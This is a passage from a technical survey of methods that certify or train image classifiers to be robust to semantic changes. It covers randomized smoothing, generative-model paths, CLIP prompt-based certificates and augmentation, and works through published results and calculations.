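The finer angles need no network runs, so with the CIFAR-10 settings of N = 556 and n = 200, the program runs votes at 556 angles instead of about 111,000. Computing M took less than two seconds per image, and the result can be reused for any network. The votes take much more computation, up to 5.6 million network runs for one image at the maximum of 10,000 copies per angle. To reduce this, the program ends each vote as soon as its outcome is clear and stops testing the image at the first angle that fails.

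To avoid sudden changes at the corners, the program blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture. This removes about 21% of a square picture. Scaling works the same way as rotation.

### What TSS could certify

Li and colleagues tested 500 images from each collection. The table shows certified accuracy, with the range of the change in brackets.

| Change | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
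|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness offset | 98.2% (0.5) | 87.0% (0.4) | 70.0% (0.4) |
| Brightness and contrast | 97.6% (50% each) | 82.4% (40% each) | 61.4% (40% each) |
| Shift with mirrored edges | 99.6% (8 pixels) | 80.8% (20 pixels) | 50.0% (100 pixels) |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius | 90.6% (36) | 63.6% (16) | 51.6% (36) |
| Rotation | 97.4% (50°) | 63.6% (30°) | 30.4% (30°) |
| Scaling | 97.2% (30%) | 58.8% (30%) | 26.4% (30%) |
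| Rotation and brightness | 97.0% (50°, 0.2) | 70.2% (10°, 0.1) | 26.8% (30°, 0.2) |

These were the first substantial certificates against semantic transformations on full-size ImageNet photographs. The last row includes the tilts and offsets of the van requirement, apart from clipping. On CIFAR-10, TSS also certified a larger share of images than DeepG, the bounding method from the previous section. For rotations of up to 10°, TSS certified 70.6% and DeepG 62.5%; for rotations of up to 30°, TSS certified 63.6% and DeepG 10.6%. Super-DeepG certified 65% at 10°, though on a different network. Its guarantee is deterministic and takes only seconds per image to compute, compared with up to about 200 seconds for TSS.

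The benefit of smoothing depends strongly on the kind of change. The next table compares smoothed and ordinary networks on ImageNet, where the ordinary network classified 74.4% of the unaltered images correctly. "Under attack" means the accuracy after a search for harmful settings within the range.

| Change | Ordinary network, under attack | Smoothed, unaltered images | Smoothed, under attack | Smoothed, certified |
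|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.4 | 18.4% | 72.2% | 70.4% | 70.0% |
| Rotation up to 30° | 37.0% | 46.2% | 37.8% | 30.4% |
| Scaling up to 30% | 49.8% | 50.8% | 36.4% | 26.4% |

For brightness, the smoothed network loses two points on unaltered images and gains more than 50 under attack. For rotation, it loses 28 points and does hardly any better under attack than the ordinary network, and for scaling it does worse than the ordinary network. Li and colleagues say this is because a single rotation or scaling is too weak to defeat even an undefended network. Another reason is probably that the certificате for rotation and scaling needs pixel noise, which makes photographs harder to recognize. A stronger search might lower the ordinary network's accuracy under attack, but an engineer who cares only about scaling would give up a lot of accuracy for the proof.

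More noise allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy. For rotation on ImageNet, doubling the noise level σ from 0.25 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 9.8% to 30.4%, but doubling σ again lowered certified accuracy to 20.0%. Over the same steps, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 55.6% to 46.2% and then to 32.2%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the benefits carry over to image changes that the certificates don't cover. They ran the networks trained for blur, shifts, brightness and contrast together on the most severe image corruptions in ImageNet-C and its CIFAR-10 counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. On CIFAR-10-C, the smoothed network classified 67.4% of the images correctly, slightly more than the 65.6% for AugMix, a leading training method at the time. On ImageNet-C, it scored 21.9%, better than an ordinary network (18.3%) but worse than AugMix (25.7%).

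### General Lipschitz and combined changes

Li and colleagues had to derive a separate proof for each combination of transformations. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2024) replaces these proofs with a numerical procedure that works for any combination of resolvable transformations. The procedure calculates how fast, in the worst case, the winning label's share of votes could fall as the transformation parameters move away from the original image. Adding up this worst-case loss along a path of parameter values shows how far the path can go before the share might drop to one half. For a single brightness offset, the procedure gives the same result as the Gaussian formula.

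The procedure also handles gamma correction, which raises each pixel value to a power, as cameras and screens do. Korzh and colleagues compared the method with TSS on 500 ImageNet images.

| Change | General Lipschitz | TSS |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness up to 0.4 | 69% | 68% |
| Contrast up to 40%, brightness up to 0.4 | 62% | 59% |
| Shift up to 56 pixels in each direction | 49% | 28% |
| Shift up to 56 pixels, brightness up to 0.2 | 46% | 2% |
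| Shift up to 25 pixels, contrast up to 20% | 9% | not given |
| Shift up to 15 pixels, contrast up to 20%, brightness up to 0.2 | 6% | not given |
| Shift up to 3 pixels, blur, contrast up to 5%, brightness up to 0.1 | 20% | not given |

Certified accuracy collapses when shifts and contrast changes are combined. Korzh and colleagues explain that the random copies then vary so much that the correct label often gets less than half of the votes, which is too few for their method to certify. In theory, the method can handle any combination of resolvable changes, but in practice each added change can leave the correct label with too few votes.

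The comparison may understate what TSS can do. Li and colleagues report 32.8% for TSS on ImageNet with blur, shifts of up to 10 pixels, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 20%. The shift, brightness and contrast ranges are all wider than in the last row of the table, where General Lipschitz reaches 20%. But Li and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image instead of 1,000 and trained their networks differently, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the certification methods.

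General Lipschitz does not cover rotation or scaling, and its worst-case rates are numerical estimates. Korzh and colleagues found that finer calculations changed these rates very little, but the procedure does not subtract the remaining error from the result. The stated confidence of 99.9% therefore covers the vote count but not the numerical error.

### How many copies the vote needs

The true share p_A is unknown, so a certificate must use a lower limit calculated from a finite number of votes. Usually, a small first batch of copies determines the leading label, and a larger second batch gives a lower limit on that label's share at a confidence of, say, 99.9%. The classifier abstains if the limit is not above one half. With 950 "van" votes out of 1,000, the lower limit is about 0.925, which reduces the certified brightness offset from 0.49 to 0.43.

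The number of copies also limits the radius that can be certified. If all the votes agree, the radius is about 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000. This explains why, in TSS, certified accuracy on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels was 0% with σ = 20 pixels and 50.0% with σ = 30. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only about 76 pixels when σ = 20, and certifying 100 pixels would take roughly 24 million copies.

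Li and colleagues report certification times of about 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. At that rate, the 5,000 van photographs would take 12 to 116 days on the single graphics card they used. The copies are independent, so using more cards would reduce the time proportionally.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the vote from the original image in a single run. On separate images, they measure how much this network overestimates the leading label's share, and choose a deduction δ that covers the overestimate for nearly all of them. The radius is then σ × Φ⁻¹(predicted share − δ). In their tests, certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the full vote's, and after about 100,000 images the method had saved as much computation as its preparation required.

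This works only for images that resemble those used to choose δ. If the camera moves to a new city, or an attacker selects images on which the second network is overconfident, the stated confidence no longer applies. Park and colleagues use pixel noise rather than transformations, but a vote over brightness offsets produces the same kind of shares, so a second network could presumably learn to predict those too.

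### Vision-language models

A vision-language model rarely repeats an answer word for word, so counting votes requires first deciding which answers agree. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) use a second language model as a judge. The judge can sort answers into harmful and harmless ones, match them to a fixed list of robot commands, or group those that mean the same, so that "a van" and "it's a delivery van" count as votes for one answer.

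They tested the first of these uses on LLaVA 1.6, an open vision-language model, with Gemma 2 as the judge. The prompts asked for harmful content, and an attacker could alter the accompanying image to make the model comply. With 100 noisy copies, the average certified radius was about half as large as with 10,000. A vote took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000 on four data-centre graphics cards, while one ordinary answer took about 1.6 seconds.

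The judge's mistakes affect the certificate. Seferis and colleagues prove for two kinds of answer that if the judge errs at a rate ε, and q is the lower limit on the share it reports, the true share is at least

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

When q is above one half, this is never less than q, so they conclude that the uncorrected radius is safe with any judge that errs less than half the time. But the proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to mislabel a harmful answer and a harmless one. Suppose only 45% of the answers are harmless, and the judge labels all of those correctly but labels 20% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 56% of the answers harmless, so with enough copies the system certifies the wrong majority. Measuring the two error rates separately would avoid this.

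Seferis and colleagues used pixel noise, so their certificates provide very little information about robustness to lighting changes. The vote would work the same way with random brightness offsets, and the composition rule depends on the image, not on the model. Recent work on smoothing seems to have concentrated on pixel noise and on changes inside the network. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026), for example, adds noise to a network's internal values and to the human-readable concepts it predicts before naming a bird species. The concept-based network generally had smaller certified radii than an ordinary one when noise was added to the internal values, and no consistent advantage when it was added to the concepts. These certificates cover internal changes up to a certain size, but a tester would still have to find out which changes to a photograph cause them.

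### Objections to smoothed certificates

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies it and then deploys the base classifier alone has no guarantee. The deployed system has to classify many transformed copies of every image and take a vote. It can use fewer copies than certification does, but 100 copies per image at 30 images per second still requires 3,000 network runs per second. Near the edge of the certified range, the winning label may have barely more than half of the votes, and a small sample can then produce a tie or the wrong winner. A well-designed system therefore abstains when the vote is close.

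Hu and colleagues, whose deterministic method LipNeXt competes with smoothing, argue that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical because a certificate can be false, even if this happens in less than 0.1% of cases, and that lowering this rate requires many more copies. The first point is correct, and for 5,000 photographs a rate of 0.1% would mean up to five false certificates. The second is weaker, because reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same radius when votes are unanimous, and slightly more than doubles it when they are divided. The risk is harder to control if a tester repeats failed votes until they succeed, since each attempt is another chance of a false certificate.

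Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue more broadly that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Like a Lipschitz certificate, a smoothed certificate can belong to a wrong prediction, so an attacked image can also be certified. They give the example of a classifier that assigns the same class a probability of 75% whatever the image. With σ = 0.3, every image would get a certified brightness offset of 0.2.

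They correctly conclude that a certificate does not show whether an image has been attacked. But a certificate can still be useful if we know how much an attacker can change the image. If nobody can change the brightness by more than 0.1, and an incoming image has a certified radius of 0.49, the original photograph must be within that radius. The smoothed classifier would therefore have given the same label without a brightness attack, although that label may be wrong.

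Cullen and colleagues also warn that attackers can use certificates to see where searching is pointless, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They respond to the argument that partial protection is better than none by saying that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other defences. They offer no study of users to support this prediction.

Their objection that attackers can choose changes outside the certified set applies to semantic certificates as much as to pixel ones. An attacker who faces a certificate for brightness can tilt the picture or add a small adversarial perturbation. Li and colleagues certified all three together on ImageNet, for rotations of up to 30°, brightness offsets of up to 0.2 and an extra L2 change of up to 0.05, with a certified accuracy of 26.6%. But an L2 change of 0.05 only lets an attacker change one of the image's 150,528 values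 by about 13 grey levels, or all of them by about a thirtieth of a grey level.

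## Proving robustness to changes that have no formula

The proofs so far need a formula for the change, but some changes, such as snow on the roof of a van, have none. Researchers have replaced the formula in two ways. Some use a generative model to produce the images between two versions of a scene, and prove that the classifier's output stays the same on all of them. Others describe the change in words and calculate how a vision-language model's label changes as the image's embedding moves in the direction of those words.

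### A line through a generator's input space

A generative model produces an image from a vector of numbers, called the latent vector. In many such models, the image changes gradually as the latent vector moves. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, used this to define a turn of the head. They trained autoencoders on photographs of faces. The encoder compresses a face into a latent vector of 32 or 64 numbers, and the decoder turns the vector back into a face. They encoded a photograph as e₁ and its mirror image as e₂, and took the straight line between them:

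e(α) = e₁ + α(e₂ − e₁), with α running from 0 to 1

The head faces one way at one end of the line and the opposite way at the other, and the decoder generates images of it at the angles in between. The classifier has to give the same answer for every image along the line. This is a listed transformation with one parameter, except that a trained network replaces the formula. For the van, the two ends could be a photograph in sunshine and one in snow.

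The decoder and the classifier together form one long network with α as its only unknown. The linear bounds used for brightness and rotation don't work well here, because any such bound that includes the two end images also includes their pixel-by-pixel average, a double exposure of a head facing both ways. Mohapatra and colleagues had the same problem with blends of rotated digits, so they split the range of angles into small pieces. Mirman and colleagues instead follow the path itself through the network.

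Each layer of a ReLU network turns a straight line of inputs into a chain of straight segments, which bends wherever a neuron switches between zero and a positive value. ExactLine, an earlier method by Sotoudeh and Thakur, describes this path exactly by recording every bend. In a decoder, the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

ApproxLine, a verifier by Mirman and colleagues, keeps the long segments and replaces groups of short neighbouring ones with boxes. It passes these boxes through the remaining layers using interval bounds.

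The paper's worked example starts with four segments, which hold 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% of the path. A ReLU layer splits two of them, making six. ApproxLine puts the first five, which are short and close together, into one box that holds 60% of the path, and keeps the sixth as it is. At the output, the box is entirely on the right side of the boundary between two labels, but the last segment contains a point on the wrong side. The label therefore holds on at least 60% of the path. Finding where the last segment crosses the boundary gives the exact share. If the last segment had also been entirely on the right side, ApproxLine would have certified the whole path.

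### What ApproxLine proved about faces

The main tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled with 40 attributes, at 64 by 64 pixels. The decoder had 74,128 neurons and the attribute classifier 24,676. For 100 pairs of photographs with matching attributes, ApproxLine calculated upper and lower bounds on the average share of the path where the classifier's answers stayed the same. The bounds were less than 0.002 apart on average, and each calculation took less than 30 seconds. Exact tracking often ran out of memory, and random sampling often exceeded the 60-second limit. On MNIST, two precise methods based on convex bounds could not prove anything about any of 100 pairs.

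For one photograph and its mirror image, Mirman and colleagues proved that the classifier's predictions for at least 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same over the entire turn of the head. They also added a moustache to one face by moving its latent vector in a direction calculated from the training photographs. The predictions for 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", provably stayed the same along the whole path. The prediction for "no beard" stayed the same on only 83.5% of it.

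The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), calls the verifier GenProve and also mentions changes in age and hair colour.

### Whether the generator makes the intended change

The result for "no beard" has two possible explanations. The classifier may misclassify a moustache as a beard, or the decoder may have added a beard along with the moustache. The second is quite likely if the direction reflects the average difference between faces with and without a moustache, since many men with a moustache also have a beard. The proof does not show which explanation is correct. As Mirman and colleagues point out, either network, the generator or the classifier, can be used to check the other if it is trusted. If the user trusts neither, the proof shows only how far the two networks agree.

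The path also starts at the decoder's reconstruction, not at the original photograph. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and a vector of 32 or 64 numbers cannot preserve all of them, so the original is usually not on the path and the certificate doesn't cover it. For example, an autoencoder for street scenes could lose a distant pedestrian, and the certificate would then cover only images without the pedestrian.

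The images in the middle of the path can be worse than those at the ends. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) followed straight lines through the latent space of StyleGAN2, an image generator. The images midway had warped shapes, deformed textures and objects whose class was unclear. A classifier that changes its label on such an image may not have made a mistake.

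Curved paths gave better pictures, but only with a suitable measure of distance. When distance was measured using the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, the paths still contained fading and sudden changes of class, but they were smooth when the ResNet-50 had been trained for robustness. ApproxLine works with straight lines, so it would have to cover a curved path with many short straight pieces.

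Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, try to control the path better. Two photographs usually differ in several ways, so a line between them can drift away from the intended change. Their framework, GCERT, instead starts from one image and moves its latent vector z in a direction v that stands for a single kind of change:

image(t) = G(z + t × v)

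Here G is the generator and t sets the strength of the change. GCERT relies on two properties of the latent space. Independence means that moving in one direction changes one attribute without changing the others, and continuity means that a small move causes only a small change in the image. When both properties hold, a verifier can treat t much like a brightness offset.

A user still has to check that a direction makes the intended change. For a rotation, the user can calculate the correct image and compare it with the generated one, but a generator is least needed here because rotation already has a formula. For a change in weather, no formula gives the correct image, so people have to judge the generated pictures.

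Even a perfect direction produces only one line of images per photograph, such as one van under one steadily deepening snowfall. Other methods cover wider regions of the latent space. Mangal and colleagues divide it into boxes and bound the classifier's Lipschitz constant over the images from each box. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) attaches an invertible encoder to the network so that a verifier can check whole sets of latent vectors, such as those representing changes in pose or viewpoint. These methods also inherit the generator's mistakes, and they need a generator trained on enough images of the right kind, of which few may exist for a rare condition such as a dust storm.

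### Two prompts instead of a generator

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need for data by describing the change in words. Its method is for models such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place images and texts in one embedding space. CLIP measures how well an image and a text match by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Because every embedding has length 1, this equals the dot product (the sum of the products of their corresponding entries). It is 1 for identical embeddings and 0 for perpendicular ones. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with one text per label, such as "a photo of a van" and "a photo of a bus", and picks the label whose text is most similar.

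The certificate takes four steps:

1. The tester writes two prompts that differ only in one attribute, such as "a photo of a van" and "a photo of a snowy van". Their embeddings, u and u′, span a plane.
2. The program sets up two perpendicular directions of length 1 in this plane. The first, e₁, is u itself. The second, e₂, is what remains of u′ after subtracting the part that points along u, scaled to length 1.
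3. It splits the image's embedding z into a part inside the plane, whose length is r, and a part z⊥ perpendicular to the plane.
4. It turns the part inside the plane to an angle φ and leaves the other part unchanged:

γ(φ) = r(cos φ × e₁ + sin φ × e₂) + z⊥

The angle starts at the image's own position in the plane. It ends at the position of the second prompt in the text-specified version, and at that of a reference photograph showing the change in the image-specified version.

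The program runs the image encoder on the photograph only once, to get z, and the proof starts from z. The encoder can therefore use attention, even though attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. Leaving the encoder out of the proof makes the method fast enough for models that layer-by-layer proofs cannot handle, but it also means the proof doesn't cover how the encoder would process a changed photograph.

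### The interval on which the label holds

Let u_c be the embedding of the current label's text and u_d that of a competing label. The margin between them is the dot product of γ(φ) with u_c − u_d, which works out as

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C

where

A = r × e₁·(u_c − u_d)

B = r × e₂·(u_c − u_d)

C = z⊥·(u_c − u_d)

The label can change only at an angle where the margin to some competitor is zero. To find these angles, we combine the two waves into one:

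A cos φ + B sin φ = R cos(φ − ψ)

Here R = √(A² + B²), and ψ is the angle whose cosine is A/R and whose sine is B/R. The margin is zero where cos(φ − ψ) = −C/R. Solving this for every pair of labels and sorting the solutions divides the range into intervals, each with a constant label. The solution is exact, so there are no loose bounds and no gaps between test points.

Suppose the van's embedding starts at φ = 0, "bus" is the only competitor, and A = 0.10, B = −0.06 and C = 0.02. The margin at the start is 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. R is about 0.1166 and ψ about −0.540, so the margin reaches zero when

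cos(φ + 0.540) = −0.02/0.1166 ≈ −0.1715

φ ≈ 1.743 − 0.540 ≈ 1.20

The label "van" holds from 0 to about 1.20 radians, or 69°. This covers the intended change if the angle between the two prompts is no larger than that. For example, prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are 0.80 radians apart, so the label would hold over the full range.

In effect, γ(φ) is a prediction of where a photograph of the snowy van would lie in the embedding space, and a real photograph will lie somewhere else. Yang and colleagues allow for a misalignment δ by requiring the label to hold for every vector of length 1 within a distance δ of γ(φ). A misalignment of this size can reduce the margin by at most δ times the distance between the two label vectors, so the label is safe as long as

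m(φ) > δ × ‖u_c − u_d‖

With a misalignment of 0.05 and label vectors 0.8 apart, the margin must stay above 0.04. It falls to 0.04 when cos(φ + 0.540) = 0.02/0.1166, at φ ≈ 0.86, so the guaranteed interval shrinks from 1.20 to 0.86 radians. At a misalignment of 0.15, the margin would have to exceed 0.12, which is its starting value, so there would be no guaranteed interval.

In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the image shows a gyoza, a Japanese dumpling, and the second prompt describes a triangular one. On a scale from 0 to 1, CLIP's label stays "gyoza" up to 0.77 and then becomes "samosa". The certificate shows where the label changes but not whether the change is a mistake, since a sufficiently triangular gyoza may look like a samosa to people too. Likewise, a label that never changes could reflect excessive invariance.

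### Comparing the path with real and generated images

To test whether the path follows the intended change, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of images in which an attribute changes gradually. They embedded the images and fitted an arc through the embeddings, starting at the first one. Then they calculated the share of the arc on which CLIP keeps its initial label, and the same share for the path defined by the prompts. The discrepancy is the absolute difference between the two shares, averaged over the images. For example, if the label holds on 70% of the arc and 60% of the path for one image, the difference for that image is 10 percentage points.

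They compared both versions of their method with ExactLine, which they applied to a pixel-by-pixel blend of the first and last images. The table shows some of the results for sequences of real photographs. Lower figures mean closer agreement.

| Photographs | Change | Blend of two images | Text-specified | Image-specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | Colour | 32.8% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| Stanford Cars | Viewpoint | 31.7% | 8.2% | 5.8% |
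| UCF101 (human actions) | Viewpoint | 30.1% | 14.1% | 4.0% |
| FGVC Aircraft | Viewpoint | 31.9% | 26.8% | 27.4% |
| FGVC Aircraft | Background | 13.0% | 14.9% | 11.0% |
| Caltech101 (various objects) | Style | 10.5% | 11.9% | 7.8% |
| Food101 | Shape | 14.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flowers102 | Viewpoint | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The new method usually agrees better with the image sequences than blending does, but its text-specified version did worse for aircraft backgrounds and for style in Caltech101. Yang and colleagues nevertheless say that the method is consistently better. For aircraft seen from new viewpoints, both versions were off by more than a quarter of the path.

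Blending is also a weak baseline, because the midpoint between a red car and a blue one shows both cars overlaid. Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with ApproxLine or GCERT, which need additional data. The image-specified version receives the last image of the sequence it has to match, which probably explains part of its advantage over the text-specified version.

An average discrepancy of exactly zero shows that a method did not predict a change of label where none occurred, but not that it can locate one, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It almost certainly means that the label never changed on the arc or on the path for any of the images. Even blending scored zero for flowers seen from new viewpoints.

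The researchers used CLIP to build the sequences, so the sequences are not an independent check. They grouped photographs by their CLIP embeddings, ranked the groups by closeness to the prompt's embedding, and picked representative images from the top groups by hand. If CLIP misrepresents what "glossy" looks like, the sequence and the certificate may both reflect that error. The photographs in a sequence can also differ in ways other than the intended one.

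Yang and colleagues also used image generators to make sequences for three collections, discarding pictures with visible faults. On these sequences, the discrepancy was 0% to 9.6% for the text-specified version and 8.4% to 19.3% for blending. Generated sequences give more control over what changes, but they make at least the test depend on a generator again.

### The distance between an image and its description

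A certificate about a path of embeddings applies to photographs only if the misalignment δ is known. Yang and colleagues leave it to the user to choose a value, because measuring it would take additional annotation. They define δ as a limit on the distance between the embeddings of any image and text that match in meaning. For vectors of length 1,

distance = √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity)

In models like CLIP, images and texts tend to occupy separate regions of the embedding space, a separation called the modality gap. Yang and colleagues warn that a large gap can make their bound conservative, but it actually prevents the bound from certifying any robustness.

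If a photograph and a matching text have a cosine similarity of 0.3, their distance is √1.4, or about 1.18. The margin is the dot product of γ(φ), which has length 1, with u_c − u_d, so it can't exceed the length of u_c − u_d. But the certificate requires a margin greater than δ times that length, which is impossible when δ is 1 or more, whatever the image, change or set of labels.

A misalignment of 1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.5, so no certificate could hold unless every matching pair had a similarity above 0.5. The van has a starting margin of 0.12 and label vectors 0.8 apart, so matching pairs would need a similarity above about 0.989.

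A misalignment of 1.18 would also be much larger than the change that the certificate describes. If the part of the van's embedding inside the plane has a length of 0.3, turning it by 0.80 radians moves the embedding by only

2 × 0.3 × sin(0.40) ≈ 0.23

One could object that we should measure how far γ(φ) is from the embedding of a photograph that really shows the change, rather than the distance between images and texts. The first distance may be smaller, because γ(φ) keeps the part of the original image's embedding that lies outside the plane.

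Yang and colleagues' gyoza example gives a rough idea of the size of δ. For two of the changes, they found the photographs in the dataset closest to the fully turned embedding. These had similarities of 0.91 to 0.92, or distances of 0.40 to 0.42, about eight times the misalignment of 0.05 in the van example. With label vectors 0.8 apart, a distance of 0.40 would require a margin above 0.32, far more than the van has. These distances are not a measurement of δ, because a photograph of the same gyoza in a different shape might be closer.

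Three further checks by Yang and colleagues leave the question open. In one, they chose a range of values for δ, sampled embeddings within that distance of the path, and checked CLIP's labels. Where the certificate held, the labels almost never changed, as the proof implies. They also rarely changed where it did not hold, which Yang and colleagues take as a sign that the bound is conservative. But the CLIP model they used has embeddings with 512 entries, so typically only about 1/√512, or 4%, of a random step's length points along the difference between two labels. The misalignment between images and texts need not be random, so it could move the margin much more than a random step does.

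For the second check, they wrote families of prompts that differ in one word, such as the colour in "a photo of a red car". They ranked the prompts first by similarity to an image and then by similarity to the prompt that best fits that image. For every family, the two rankings were almost identical for some images, but the agreement varied between images and attributes.

The third check sorted photographs of two classes by their position along a line between the classes, and the share of the second class rose steadily along it. This supports the idea that differences in meaning correspond to directions in the embedding space. However, the check used a line calculated from image embeddings, so it doesn't show that the difference between two text embeddings points the same way.

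### A path of embeddings, not a set of photographs

Yang and colleagues prove that CLIP's label stays the same for every embedding on a specified part of a path. This can help an engineer compare prompts or find the attributes that bring an image close to a change of label. The proof does not cover all the photographs that people would describe as the same van in snow, because those photographs can have embeddings away from the path. Some points on the path may also not be the embedding of any image. Yang and colleagues say that their results are not guarantees for safety-critical use.

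ApproxLine and GCERT prove a stronger result because the images on their paths actually exist and the proof covers everything the classifier does with them. But their proofs also apply only to a path generated by a trained model, and a photo of a van in real snow may not be on that path.

An engineer could make the prompt-based certificate more useful by measuring errors in the margin instead of distances between embeddings. Even a large modality gap may hardly affect which label scores highest if it shifts all images in a similar way. The engineer could photograph 300 randomly chosen vans, each with and without snow. For each van, they could find the angle φ of the snowy photograph, use the snow-free photograph to predict the margin at that angle, and compare the prediction with the snowy photograph's real margin.

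Suppose the real margin is never more than 0.04 below the predicted one in the sample. By the same calculation as for hand-checked edits, larger errors would then affect less than about 1% of similar vans, with 95% confidence. The engineer could apply this tolerance to vans that nobody has photographed in snow. The guarantee would be statistical and would hold only for vans, cameras and weather like those in the sample.

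## Training models to give equivalent inputs similar outputs

The least compute-intensive way to get the same label for the van and its brighter copy is data augmentation, which means training the model on both. For each training image x, the program draws a random setting e, computes the changed copy f(x, e) and trains the model on it with the original's label. If the copy replaces the original, training takes hardly any longer.

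Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, used augmentation on CIFAR-10 with 12 kinds of blur, bad weather and digital damage. Accuracy on damaged images rose from 67.0% to 87.7%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 90.6%. But when they searched for the most harmful damage to each image, the augmented model classified only 17.8% correctly, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary model. So augmentation is a good first step if a formula can describe the change and occasional errors are tolerable, but it isn't enough if a single failure would be serious.

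Augmentation also trains the model on wrong labels if a transformation changes the correct answer. Mirroring turns a "keep left" sign into a "keep right" sign, but the copy keeps its old label. A model trained on such copies learns to ignore the direction of the arrow and can only guess between the two signs. If these two classes make up 2% of the test images, overall accuracy drops by just one percentage point. The fault is much easier to see in per-class accuracy, or in tests with edits that should change the answer.

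### Penalising different outputs

Augmentation treats the two versions of an image separately. A model that gives "van" a probability of 99% on the original and 55% on the brighter copy gets both right, though it is close to changing its answer. A consistency loss penalises this gap:

total loss = L(x, y) + λ × ‖p(x) − p(f(x, e))‖²

L(x, y) is the ordinary loss for image x with label y, p(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the labels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With two labels, both probabilities differ by 0.44 in this example, so the penalty is λ × 2 × 0.44², or about 0.39λ. If the output should move with the image, as a bounding box does, the program moves the first output in the same way before comparing the two.

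Each image needs two runs of the model, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training. But the penalty needs no labels, so training can apply it to photographs from a camera already in use. It also suits outputs such as embeddings and steering angles, where the size of the difference matters.

The 2019 study of invariance-inducing regularization added such a penalty to training on rotated and shifted images. On CIFAR-10, this reduced errors on the worst rotations and shifts by about a fifth. If λ is too large, however, the model can keep the penalty low by giving every image nearly the same probabilities, which lowers its confidence on all images, including unaltered ones.

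### Training on the worst of several copies

A model that has to withstand the worst setting can train on it. For each image, the program draws k random settings, runs the model on all k copies, and trains on the copy with the highest loss. The model's weights w are chosen to minimise the average over all training images of

max over i from 1 to k of L(f(x, eᵢ), y)

A gradient search can replace the random draws. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) compared both methods with plain augmentation, using a generative model to change the images. The table averages the results over seven tests with house numbers and traffic signs, covering brightness, contrast, snow, haze and rain.

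| Training | Average accuracy under the new conditions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.0% |
| Against small pixel changes | 48.1% |
| Random copies | 68.5% |
| Worst of k copies | 69.4% |
| Gradient search | 64.2% |

Choosing the worst copy gained only one point over random copies. One reason is that these tests measure average accuracy, while the method is designed for the worst case. Another is that Robey and colleagues' pseudocode draws random settings for a whole batch of images k times and keeps the draw with the highest total loss, instead of choosing the worst copy of each image. Hard and easy settings largely cancel out within a batch, so with 64 images this raises the loss only about an eighth as much as choosing for each image separately.

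The extra computation is considerable. A forward pass through a model takes about half as much computation as the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. On that assumption, training on the original plus the worst of ten copies takes about five times as long as ordinary training, training with ten steps of gradient search takes about ten times as long, and training on the original plus three random copies takes four times as long. These figures exclude the time needed to generate the copies.

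If the range is too wide, the copy with the highest loss often no longer shows the object, as also happens in tests that search for failures. Much of the training then uses meaningless images. Warning signs are falling accuracy on unaltered photographs and a training loss that stays high.

### Learning the changes from pictures

Wong and Kolter's method can learn a change without a formula from pairs of photographs that show the same scene with and without it. A fixed camera that photographs the same parked van in all weathers could supply such pairs. An encoder sees both pictures and compresses the difference into a short vector z. A generator g then receives the unaltered picture and z, and learns to rebuild the changed one. Another network learns to predict from the unaltered picture alone which values of z are typical. After rescaling, so that typical values centre on zero, the set of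 equivalent images is

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Training can draw z at random from this ball or search the ball for the z that raises the loss most. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, including those for three kinds of damage that were in neither the generator's nor the classifier's training data.

| Training | Unaltered images | The 12 kinds of damage | Three other kinds | Worst damage found |
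|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| Copies with real damage | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Copies with generated damage | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Worst generated damage | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 16.8% |
| Against small L2 changes | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% | 20.6% |
| Against small L-infinity changes | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 23.6% |

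Training on generated damage gave better results than training on the damaged images themselves, and it lowered scores on unaltered images by less than one point. But the last column favours those models, because the generator used in their training also produces the attacks.

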